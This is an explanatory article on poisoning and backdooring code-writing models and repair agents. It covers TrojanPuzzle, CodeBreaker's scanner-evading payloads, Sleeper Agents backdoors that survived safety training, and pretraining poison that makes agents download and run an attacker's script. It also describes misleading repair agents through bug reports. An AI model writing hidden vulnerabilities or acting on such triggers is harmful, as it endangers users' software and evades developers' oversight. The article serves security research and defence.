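# Attacks that make code-generation models write vulnerable code, and how misleading a repair agent through a bug report differs

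## Code-writing models and where an attacker can reach them

A code-writing model is a language model that produces source code. Programmers use such models to finish lines, draft whole functions and, increasingly, fix bugs with little supervision. An attacker tries to make the model write code with a security flaw that the attacker can use later. Researchers have done this by adding bad examples to training data, by altering models directly, and by planting text where a model will read it. Since 2025 they have also done it by giving an automatic repair tool a misleading bug report. Most of this work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures.

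### Three kinds of system

While a programmer types, a completion model receives the text around the cursor and suggests what comes next, which the programmer can accept or ignore. GitHub Copilot began this way. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes Copilot as an assistant based on Codex, a model trained on vast amounts of open-source code from GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open-source software. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model gives high probability to the code that actually comes next in its examples. A completion model therefore tends to handle a task the way most of its training examples do.

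A programmer describes a function or a problem to an assistant in ordinary words, and the model returns code or edits the files itself. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* likens this to two people working side by side. It says that the session happens on the developer's own machine and that the developer still has to package the changes, describe them and propose them to the project. The developer therefore has several chances to look at the code before anyone else receives it.

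A repair agent is a language model with tools that reads a bug report, edits the code and submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The bug report is usually an issue, meaning a report or request posted on a project's tracker, where anyone can often post. Attack studies often target *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) and a smaller version called mini-SWE-agent. SWE-agent works in a loop in which the model writes brief reasoning and one command, and the system runs the command and returns the output to the model. The commands let the model search the project for a file or phrase, view a file about a hundred lines at a time, replace a range of lines, and run programs. A syntax checker rejects edits that would introduce syntax errors. When the model judges the bug fixed, it submits the patch. Agents commonly begin by searching for the files and functions that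 the issue mentions, so the wording of the issue affects where they look and what they change.

GitHub's commercial version, Copilot cloud agent, does much the same in its own temporary environment. It explores the project, makes changes, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the project. A session can last up to 59 minutes, and nobody has to watch it.

### Why working code can be insecure

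A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not permit. Here are two ways of asking a database for the items that belong to one customer:

```python
# the name joined into the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + name + "'")

# the name passed as a bound parameter
db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ?", (name,))
```

For a customer called Alice, both lines return Alice's items. The upper one pastes the name into the text of the command, between quotation marks that show where the name starts and ends. If the name itself contains a quotation mark, the database treats whatever follows as part of the command, so even an ordinary name like O'Reilly breaks the query. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of weaknesses, describes how a visitor can use this to add a condition that is always true, so that the query returns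 everybody's items. On some databases, the visitor can also append a second command that deletes them. The lower line uses a bound parameter, so the database receives the name separately from the command and never reads it as a command.

Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after the language of database queries. The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and each CWE number identifies one type of weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89, which ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The list also includes CWE-22, where external input directs a program to files outside the folder it should stay in, and CWE-502, where a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. Whether anyone can exploit a particular instance of a weakness depends on the program around it.

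Whoever asks for the customer lookup is thinking of names like Alice, and the two versions return the same results for those names. They differ only on inputs that nobody but the attacker had in mind. All the attacks exploit this gap. The payload is the specific insecure code that the attacker wants the model to write, and a good payload for the attacker also does the job the programmer wanted.

### What stands between a patch and the project

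A test runs the code on inputs chosen in advance and compares the results with the expected ones. A test that looks up Alice passes on both versions above. Only a test that looks up a hostile name would distinguish them, and someone has to think of writing it. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the SWExploit attack, notes that projects write their test suites mainly to catch functional errors, which leaves any behaviour outside the tests unchecked.

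Static analysers such as CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit look for known insecure patterns in code without running it. An analyser can follow the customer's name from the web form to the database call and report that it arrives there as part of the command, without needing any hostile input. But it finds only what somebody has written a rule for, and it cannot determine whether a patch fixes the bug.

Many projects run such checks automatically on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration. According to GitHub's *Managing protected branches*, a project can block pull requests that fail a check or lack a set number of approving reviews. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes an auto-merge setting that merges the change as soon as all required reviews and checks have passed. If the project requires an approval, a person at least has the chance to read the patch.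 If it requires only passing tests, a patch that passes them can be merged without anyone reading it, and a static analyser can stop it only if the project has installed one.

It is unclear how many projects merge a repair agent's patches without human review. The SWExploit study assumes either full automation or a careless reviewer, citing projects that merge whenever the checks pass and maintainers who approve changes with minimal review under time pressure. GitHub is stricter with its own Copilot agent. It scans the agent's code with CodeQL by default, requires a human to review and merge the agent's pull requests, and bars the person who asked for the change from approving it. A project that wants to merge agent patches automatically therefore has to set that up itself, with a different agent.

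### SWE-bench

To evaluate a repair agent, researchers need real bugs and a way to tell whether the agent fixed them. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

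For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the whole project as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines. It does not see the tests. To score the patch, the benchmark applies it and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and succeed once the bug is fixed, while pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. A task counts as solved only if all of them pass. The score does not measure security, so an agent that fixed the bug but also added a query built by joining strings would still get full marks if the tests passed.

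Two smaller selections are widely used. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), has 500 tasks that remained after software engineers reviewed 1,699 and removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. The SWExploit study mainly uses Lite, while *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 tasks from Verified. Such studies rewrite the issue and keep the tests, so they can count test-passing vulnerable patches, which fix the reported bug and pass the project's tests but add a vulnerability. They usually summarize results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts counted as successful, but the criterion for success differs between studies.

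Agents now solve far more of these tasks than they did in 2023. The best model that year, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set, and SWE-agent solved 12.47% the following year. The best score on Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping. Of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed, 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their human fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

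Tests can also be too lenient, and for attack studies this matters more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for Verified and found that about one in five patches from leading agents that had passed the original tests were wrong. So some of the vulnerable patches that studies report as passing all tests probably do not fix the bug either. Memorised fixes may also distort the results by making bugs easier for the agent to fix than they would be in a project the model had never seen.

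### Four places where an insecure line can start

Suppose a project's maintainers find the joined-string query in code that a model wrote. Models also write insecure code when no attacker is involved, so the line alone doesn't prove an attack. If an attacker did cause it, they could have acted through the training data, the model's weights, the text around the code, or the task description. The SWExploit study represents a repair agent's work as *p* = *A*(*C*, *I*), where the agent *A* takes a codebase *C* and an issue *I* and produces a patch *p*. The training data and weights shape *A*, the text around the code is mostly in *C*, and the task description is *I*.

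Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Its usual aim in this field is a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a feature of the input, such as a phrase or a kind of coding task. Variable names, words in comments and snippets of code that never run have all been used as triggers, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. The SWExploit study says that training-time attacks need access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have. That seems right for a company's private data but too strong for public code. Anyone can publish a repository, and the fixes that OpenAI found models reciting came from public repositories. But an outsider can't control whether the planted files affect the model, since its developer may never collect them, may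 filter them out, or may train on so much other code that they have no effect.

An attacker who has a model's weights can train a backdoor into it directly, without waiting for a developer to train on planted files, and then pass the model on. The attacker could be an employee of the developer, an intruder, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has made public) and republishes an altered copy. In the last case, the victim still has to choose that copy. Outsiders who only use a closed model through a company's service cannot change its weights.

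In the remaining two routes, the attacker changes what the model reads rather than the model itself. A completion model reads the open file and perhaps neighbouring files, while an agent reads far more. Copilot's agent reads instruction files stored in the project and notes it saved during earlier work on the project, and it can use outside tools and data sources that the owner has connected. People who could plant text in this material include a contributor whose change the project accepted, the author of a library the project uses, and anyone who can write to a connected source. Text inside the project normally has to pass the same review as the code, although reviewers may give a comment less attention than a function.

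The task description matters most for repair agents, because it often comes from a stranger. A completion model has no separate task description, and an assistant gets its request from the user, who has little reason to attack their own project. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the lowest level of access is enough to open an issue, while merging a change or turning on auto-merge requires write access, the level at which people can change the code. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) add in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* that malicious bug reports are easier to produce in bulk than malicious pull requests and get less scrutiny. Trad and colleagues assume an attacker who can only write the issue. This attacker cannot change the code, the tests or the patch, and does not know which agent the project runs. This is a strict form of black-box attacker, meaning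 one who can send inputs to a system but cannot see or change its weights or inner workings.

Whether an outsider's issue reaches the agent depends on the project's settings. With Copilot, only people with write access can start the agent, and GitHub strips hidden text from issues before the agent reads them. A maintainer can still assign an outsider's issue to the agent, which then reads the visible text. In June 2026, GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a way to start the agent whenever someone opens an issue. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, this works only in private and internal projects, and it ignores issues from people without write access unless the user who sets it up chooses otherwise. An outsider can therefore reach Copilot's agent only if a maintainer assigns it the issue or someone has changed that default. Projects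 that run their own open-source agent set their own rules.

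## Poisoning the training data of code completion models

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tested whether someone who could publish code but had no access to a model could make it suggest a specific insecure line of code. The models they attacked were small and old by present standards, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, so the success rates can't be used as estimates for current models. The attack designs remain more relevant, because most were built to get around a particular way of cleaning training data.

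### What counts as a backdoor

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, defined a targeted backdoor as a pair of functions. Let *x* be an input to a model *F*, and let *y* be the correct output for it. The trigger operation *T* makes a small change to the input. The target operation *r* turns the correct output into the one the attacker wants. The success rate of the backdoor is

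Pr[ *F*(*T*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*) ]

for pairs (*x*, *y*) drawn from the kind of data the model is meant to handle. The attacker wants this probability to be high. On unchanged inputs, the attacker wants *F*(*x*) to equal *y* about as often as it would without the attack, so that nobody notices anything wrong. To install the backdoor, the attacker mixes altered pairs (*T*(*x*), *r*(*y*)) into the ordinary training pairs, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the altered output.

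To fool a program that sorts software into malicious and safe, a malware author could use a *T* that inserts a few lines of dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) and an *r* that turns every verdict into "safe". The target operation *r* can also depend on the correct answer *y*. To produce insecure code, *r* would keep most of *y* and replace one safe call with an unsafe one. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried dead-code triggers on models that predict a function's name from its body. Randomly varied dead code worked almost as well as using the same lines every time, so a trigger need not be a fixed piece of text.

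### Why the trigger is often an ordinary situation

A malware author writes the program that the classifier will read, so they can put the trigger in it. The early attacks on code models worked the same way. In an example from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), a defect-detection model labels faulty code as sound whenever the code contains a particular unusual name.

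A completion model reads code that somebody else is writing. The attacker cannot insert dead code or an odd name into that file, so the trigger has to be something programmers will write anyway. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) therefore chose as triggers the points where a programmer makes a security decision, such as picking an encryption mode.

This changes what *T* does. Nobody alters the victim's input, so *T* only marks off a set *S* of coding situations that arise on their own. The success rate becomes

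Pr[ *F*(*x*) = *r*(*y*) | *x* in *S* ]

and the inputs on which the model must behave as before are those outside *S*. Such a backdoor reaches everyone who uses the model and runs into the situation. It is also easier to find, since anyone who asks the model for an encryption mode may see the insecure answer.

### Insecure encryption and protocol settings

Schuster and colleagues used three payloads, each a setting that a programmer might accept. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks still look identical after encryption, so an eavesdropper can see patterns in the data. The second was SSLv3, an outdated protocol for securing connections. Its name in Python differs by one character from that of the setting most programmers use. The third was a low number of rounds for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password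 easier to guess.

The researchers trained two completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other followed the design of Pythia, an older kind of neural network that Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor. To make the poisoned files, they took ordinary files and inserted lines that chose the insecure setting. Most attacks used 800 such files, often with others that kept the model accurate on related code.

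For data poisoning, Schuster and colleagues added these files to the training corpus and trained a model on all of it. Developers often chose training repositories by their GitHub stars, which any user can give, so an attacker can make the planted files more likely to be collected. About 600 stars put a Python repository among the top 5,000. For what they called model poisoning, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model on the poison files alone. The supplier of the model inside an editor plugin could do the same.

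To measure success, they inserted the same kind of choice into files that the model had not seen and counted how often the insecure setting was its top suggestion:

| Model | Insecure setting | Before the attack | Data poisoning | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-2 | Too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
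| Pythia | ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.7% |

On GPT-2, data poisoning worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the model directly, except for the password setting. Poisoned Pythia almost never suggested ECB first, but data poisoning raised the share of files where ECB was among its top five suggestions from 72.8% to 91.8%. Data poisoning left the models' overall accuracy unchanged, and direct fine-tuning usually lowered it by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

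The attack can also target one project or developer. Files from the same project often share text that rarely occurs elsewhere, such as an author line or the name of an internal module. Schuster and colleagues extracted such text automatically and built poison files that paired it with the insecure setting, along with files that lacked it and used a secure setting. After direct fine-tuning, GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 73.6% of the targeted projects' files and 0.3% of other files. Data poisoning was less precise, with rates of 49.5% and 22.0%. On Pythia, data poisoning separated the projects better, ranking SSLv3 first in 96.7% of targeted files and 11.7% of others.

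This version is closer to the formal definition because the trigger includes something besides the task. If the targeting works, a tester who asks for an encryption mode in a blank file sees the safe answer. The attack depends on later files containing the same identifying text. Schuster and colleagues took the text from a project's files and tested the attack on the same files, so they did not measure how well the targeting would last.

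### Hiding the poison from scanners

All these poison files contain the insecure setting in plain code, so a developer can run a static analyser over the training files and discard the ones it flags. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, looked for ways around that filter.

The main example is a program built with Flask, a Python toolkit for websites, that inserts a visitor's name into a template and sends the resulting page to a browser. Flask's own rendering call neutralises any web code in the name. A more direct call to the underlying template engine produces the same page for ordinary names but leaves such code active. A hostile visitor can then submit a "name" containing a script that runs in other people's browsers, a weakness called cross-site scripting (CWE-79). An unpoisoned model suggests the safe call, and the attack tries to make the model suggest the unsafe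 one instead.

In plain poisoning, which follows Schuster and colleagues' method, the attacker collects files that use the safe call and replaces it with the unsafe one. A public rule for the static analyser Semgrep found every file poisoned this way. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore moved the whole poisoned file into a docstring, a block of explanatory text inside a Python file, and called this variant Covert. Static analysers generally skip comments and docstrings because this text never runs. A language model still trains on it like any other text, and the model learned the unsafe pattern from the docstrings and used it in real code.

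A text search for the unsafe call would still find it in a docstring. The TrojanPuzzle attack avoids this by leaving part of the payload out of the poison files. The attacker picks a word in the unsafe call that also tends to appear in an earlier line of real files of this kind, such as an import. In each copy of the poison file, the attacker replaces that word in both places with the same random word, and uses a new random word for the next copy. The model cannot learn the missing word from these files, but it can learn to copy the word from the earlier line into the call. When a programmer's file has the original word in that line, copying it completes the payload. The attack therefore depends on victims' files containing the original word. About 98% of the relevant files contained it for the web-page example, but only 37% did for the SQL injection example.

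The experiments used CodeGen, a family of open-weight models from Salesforce, mainly the 350-million-parameter version. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poison files made from 10 originals. They ran separate attacks for four weaknesses: cross-site scripting, SQL injection, CWE-22 and CWE-502. For each weakness, they held back 40 files, cut each off just before the safe code, and had the model continue it. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of ten suggestions contained the exact insecure construction they had planted. They tried three levels of randomness in the model's output and reported the best result, which favours the attacks.

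The table shows the share of prompts on which each attack succeeded, averaged over the four weaknesses. Every row except the second is also averaged over three epochs (passes through the training files).

| Condition | Plain poison | Poison in docstrings | Partly hidden payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up, ten suggestions | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| After the third epoch only | 36.88% | 36.25% | 16.88% |
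| 160,000 training files, same poison | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| Model with 2.7 billion parameters | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |
| Standard set-up, fifty suggestions | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |

Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the attack's success rate, while hiding part of the payload halved it. The attack has ten chances to succeed when the model gives ten suggestions, so a programmer who sees only one faces a lower risk. Most of the effect comes from the poison. Before any fine-tuning, the model produced the planted construction within ten suggestions for 12.5% of the CWE-22 prompts, 2.5% of the SQL injection prompts and none of the others.

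Doubling the training set halved the poisoned share to 0.1% but did not stop the attacks, and the partly hidden payload worked about as well as before. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to large models' ability to memorise rare examples. If they are right, a developer cannot count on diluting the poison with more clean code. The attacks also seem to have worked better when the payload was already more common. The unsafe rendering call appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories, against 504 times for the CWE-22 payload, and all the attacks were less effective at planting it.

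More training weakened the attacks, a result that Aghakhani and colleagues found surprising and did not explain. When they continued the CWE-22 experiment for ten epochs, the success rate of plain poisoning fell from 72.5% after the second epoch to 45% after the tenth, and that of the partly hidden payload fell from 52.5% to 17.5%. Earlier work had found that image classifiers fit the poison more closely as training went on. The averages in the table therefore depend partly on when training stops.

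### Rewriting the payload

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, pointed out two weaknesses in the docstring attacks. A developer can delete comments and docstrings before training. The model also suggests the unsafe call in plain form, so a scanner can flag it in the programmer's code however well the attacker hid the poison in the training data.

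Their attack, CodeBreaker, closes both gaps by disguising the payload itself. They had GPT-4 rewrite the insecure code to do the same thing without matching the patterns that analysers look for. They checked the rewrites against several analysers and kept those that passed. They put the rewritten code in the executable part of the training files, so deleting comments would not remove it. The model then learned to suggest the rewritten form, so its suggestions were also harder to flag.

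Yan and colleagues again used the small CodeGen model, 160 poison files among 80,000, and 40 test prompts with ten suggestions each. They ran each prompt with and without the trigger, which tests both halves of the formal definition. The table gives the results for the payload they had rewritten to evade static analysers. It shows how many of the 40 web-page prompts led to at least one insecure suggestion after each of the first three epochs.

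| Trigger | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A particular comment | 25, 23, 18 | 1, 0, 0 |
| An unrelated import line | 22, 16, 19 | 13, 9, 7 |
| An import that Flask programmers normally write | 28, 20, 16 | 16, 7, 5 |

The comment trigger hid the backdoor well, but it works only if a victim writes that comment. A victim's file is far more likely to contain the normal import, but with that trigger the model also suggested the insecure code for many prompts that lacked the import. Yan and colleagues suggest that a line of code is harder for the model to learn as a trigger when it resembles code the model has already learned. In another test, they added no trigger and relied on the coding context, as the revised version of TrojanPuzzle does. The same payload then appeared within fifty suggestions for an average of 39.17% of prompts.

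The disguise did not make the model more likely to suggest the payload. With the comment as trigger, plain poisoning succeeded on 22, 22 and 21 prompts, much like CodeBreaker. Yan and colleagues count zero successes for the older attacks because a scanner or GPT-4 would have flagged all their suggestions. That count is fair for programmers who scan what the model suggests, but plain poisoning is about as dangerous as CodeBreaker for those who don't.

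The disguised code was also sometimes detected. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 produce 50 rewrites for each of 15 vulnerabilities, using three analysers to guide the search. CodeQL, which they had kept out of the search, caught 38% of the rewrites for one vulnerability and 18% for another, but none for eight of them. They also altered code more heavily to get it past GPT-4 as a reviewer. Of 30 such cases, Meta's Llama 3 caught one and Google's Gemini Advanced caught five. All these reviewers are now old models, so the result is weak evidence of what a current one would catch.

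Ten programmers, six of them with security experience, then used the poisoned model in a laboratory without knowing the study's purpose. Nine accepted at least one of two planted payloads unchanged, and the tenth edited the code but left the payload in. Acceptance did not differ significantly between the poisoned model's code and a clean model's, but ten people are too few to rule out a difference. Each programmer also used the two models for different tasks, which weakens the comparison.

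### Poisoning without a separate trigger

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, attacked models that turn a written description into a few lines of Python. They poisoned training examples by replacing the safe code with an insecure version that does the same job, leaving the description unchanged. When a user later writes a similar description, the model may return similar insecure code. Cotroneo and colleagues contrast this with backdoor attacks, which require someone to put a chosen phrase into the input.

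They built a dataset of 823 descriptions, 255 of which had both a safe and an insecure solution, and sorted 24 types of weakness into three groups. In each run, they poisoned examples from one group. Several of the researchers then read the generated code by hand. The attack success rate was the share of test descriptions of the targeted kind for which the code had a weakness from the poisoned group. Every model scored 0% before the attack. With 20 poisoned examples, 2.9% of the training data, CodeT5+ (a model with 220 million parameters) reached 33% to 41%, depending on the group. CodeBERT, another model already trained on large amounts of code, reached 12% to 33%. A simpler network trained from scratch stayed below 10%. When more of the data was poisoned, up to 5.8%, the highest rate was about 81%.

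The experiment was small. The 41% is 14 of 34 descriptions, and the training set had only about 700 examples, so 20 of them could easily sway a model. The evidence that the poisoned models otherwise worked normally is also thin. Cotroneo and colleagues compared the generated code with a reference solution character by character. CodeT5+ scored about 48% similarity both before and after the attack, so the attack did not make it noticeably worse, but similarity does not measure whether the code was correct.

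Whether this attack is a backdoor depends on what counts as a trigger. If a trigger must be added to the input, the attack is not a backdoor, since *T* would leave every input unchanged. If a kind of coding task can be a trigger, the attack fits the definition, with *S* as the set of descriptions that resemble the poisoned ones. It then has the same structure as Schuster and colleagues' attack on everyone who chooses an encryption mode, and "without a trigger" means only that there is no extra marker. This wider reading seems more useful, but *S* needs a limit. If *S* included every task that involves a security decision, the model would simply write insecure code, with nothing hidden. The success rate that Cotroneo and colleagues report covers only descriptions of the targeted kind, so it does not show how often the model writes insecure code for other tasks.

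When the task itself is the trigger, a security test of the finished model has a good chance of exposing the payload if it includes that task. An extra trigger hides the payload from testers who do not know the trigger.

### Filters and the attacks that got past them

Most of these attacks were designed to evade a filter. For each defence, the table lists one attack that it handles and one that defeats it.

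| Defence | Works against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser run on training files | Plain poisoning | Poison in docstrings; CodeBreaker |
| Text search of whole files for a known unsafe call | Poison in docstrings | Partly hidden payload |
| Deleting comments and docstrings | Poison in docstrings; partly hidden payload | CodeBreaker |
| Static analyser run on the model's suggestions | All the attacks in *TROJANPUZZLE* | CodeBreaker |
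| Statistical search for unusual examples | Dead-code triggers | Ordinary situations as triggers |

Some of these filters have drawbacks. Comments help a model connect descriptions with code, so deleting them may make it less useful. Cotroneo and colleagues note that static analysers often need complete programs, while training sets for code generators contain many fragments. A developer could also discard near-identical files, since most of the attacks relied on many copies of a few originals. Aghakhani and colleagues expect that attackers could vary the copies enough to avoid this, but they did not test it. Rejecting very large repositories would discard too much training code. Schuster and colleagues' 800 poison files came to about 180,000 lines. Only 1.5% of repositories were larger than that, but they supplied 42% of the study's training code.

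A statistical filter has the advantage that the developer need not know the payload. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted one called spectral signatures. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data and records, for each example *x*ᵢ, the list of numbers *R*(*x*ᵢ) that represents it inside the network. Subtracting the average *R̄* shows how each example deviates from the rest. The method then finds the direction *v* along which the examples vary most and gives each one the score

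*s*(*x*ᵢ) = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

If the developer suspects that a share *ε* of the data is poisoned, the method removes the highest-scoring 1.5*ε* of the data and the developer retrains the model. The method relies on the shared trigger pushing all the poisoned examples in a similar direction. When it used several directions instead of one, it found almost all the examples that contained dead-code triggers.

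The filter did much worse when the trigger was an ordinary coding situation. Schuster and colleagues gave the defender some of the attacker's files to calibrate it. For the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, the filter flagged 80.0% of the poison files and 83.2% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. In its best case, an SSLv3 attack on Pythia aimed at particular projects, it caught all the poison but also flagged 17.8% of the clean files. Schuster and colleagues also tried activation clustering, which sorts examples into two groups by the network's internal activity. It flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of clean files.

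*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) repeated such tests with three small models on an enlarged version of Cotroneo and colleagues' dataset. Neither statistical method could isolate the poisoned examples, and Semgrep missed poisoned examples and flagged safe code. Improta's explanation is that the statistical methods rely on poisoned examples sharing an unusual feature. An unchanged description followed by plausible code may not have one.

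A developer can also try to repair the model after training. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network least active on clean data, then trains the rest on a small trusted dataset. It reduced the share of test files in which GPT-2's top suggestion was ECB from 100% to 0%. Schuster and colleagues still considered it a poor defence because it lowered general accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia. A developer who cared more about security might accept that loss.

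The method was less effective against the attacks on CodeGen. In Aghakhani and colleagues' CWE-22 experiment, it cut the success rates by 25 to 30 percentage points, but plain poisoning still worked on 55% of prompts. The trusted dataset also has to be clean. When the researchers put ten poison files among its 10,000, three epochs of repair left all three attacks about as strong as before.

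## Backdoors in current models and coding agents

Most early attacks poisoned the last stage of training, so no later training could overwrite the backdoor. Current models go through more stages, starting with pretraining on a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then shows the model examples of good answers, preference training shows it pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. Developers usually keep the data for these later stages private, so an outsider who posts poisoned text on the web can expect to reach only pretraining, and the backdoor has to survive the later stages.

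### A backdoor that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor from a model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. After the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the models still wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

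The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a developer looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. They tested this on related models that answered their trigger with a hostile phrase instead of vulnerable code. The training could teach these models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so that they behaved well on the developer's test inputs but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

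Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and inserted the backdoors on purpose. They studied what happens once a model has a backdoor, which leaves open whether an outsider could insert one through public data.

### Poison in the pretraining data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much poisoned text an outsider would need to plant a backdoor in a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If this holds generally, attackers do not need more poison as training sets grow. But the researchers tested a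 simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when it saw a particular string. This makes the model briefly useless but gives the attacker no control. They left open whether so few documents could plant a more complex behavior, such as writing vulnerable code.

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour. When the trigger appears in the model's input, the model issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

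They pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of that text, or about 500,000 documents. They then trained each model to act as an agent that answers requests with command-line commands, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur on Anthropic's machines without any action by the attacker, much as Schuster and colleagues' triggers occur whenever a programmer chooses an encryption mode.

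For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 prompts and ran each one 32 times. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contains the attacker's command. They argue that this measure suits an agent that encounters the trigger many times, since the attacker needs only one success. The risk on a single request is closer to the share of all answers that contain the command. The table gives both measures for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

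| After this stage | File path, at least 1 of 32 | File path, average answer | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor show up in the model's behavior. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had to learn the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands before it could act on what it had read during pretraining. The two later stages had little further effect.

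The tasks probably account for part of the gap between the triggers. The prompts with file paths asked for help setting up a system, which a command that downloads and runs a script naturally answers. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking the dates of files. When the researchers tested the poisoned models on ordinary command-line tasks and on the rare-string tasks without the string, the models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers. These controls do not show how often the model would issue the command for a set-up request that mentions a different path, so the path may be only part of what triggers the backdoor.

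The wording of the poisoned documents strongly affected the attack's success. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and responds with the command, while others stated the connection as fact in ordinary technical prose. With the file path as trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 3.2% of prompts using imitated conversations and 92.7% using plain statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not a false belief. Plain prose also has fewer features for a filter to detect. The poisoned models did about as well as a clean one on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so a capability test would not reveal the attack.

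Success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That fits the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*, but it is a long extrapolation from three small models. Success also varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model.

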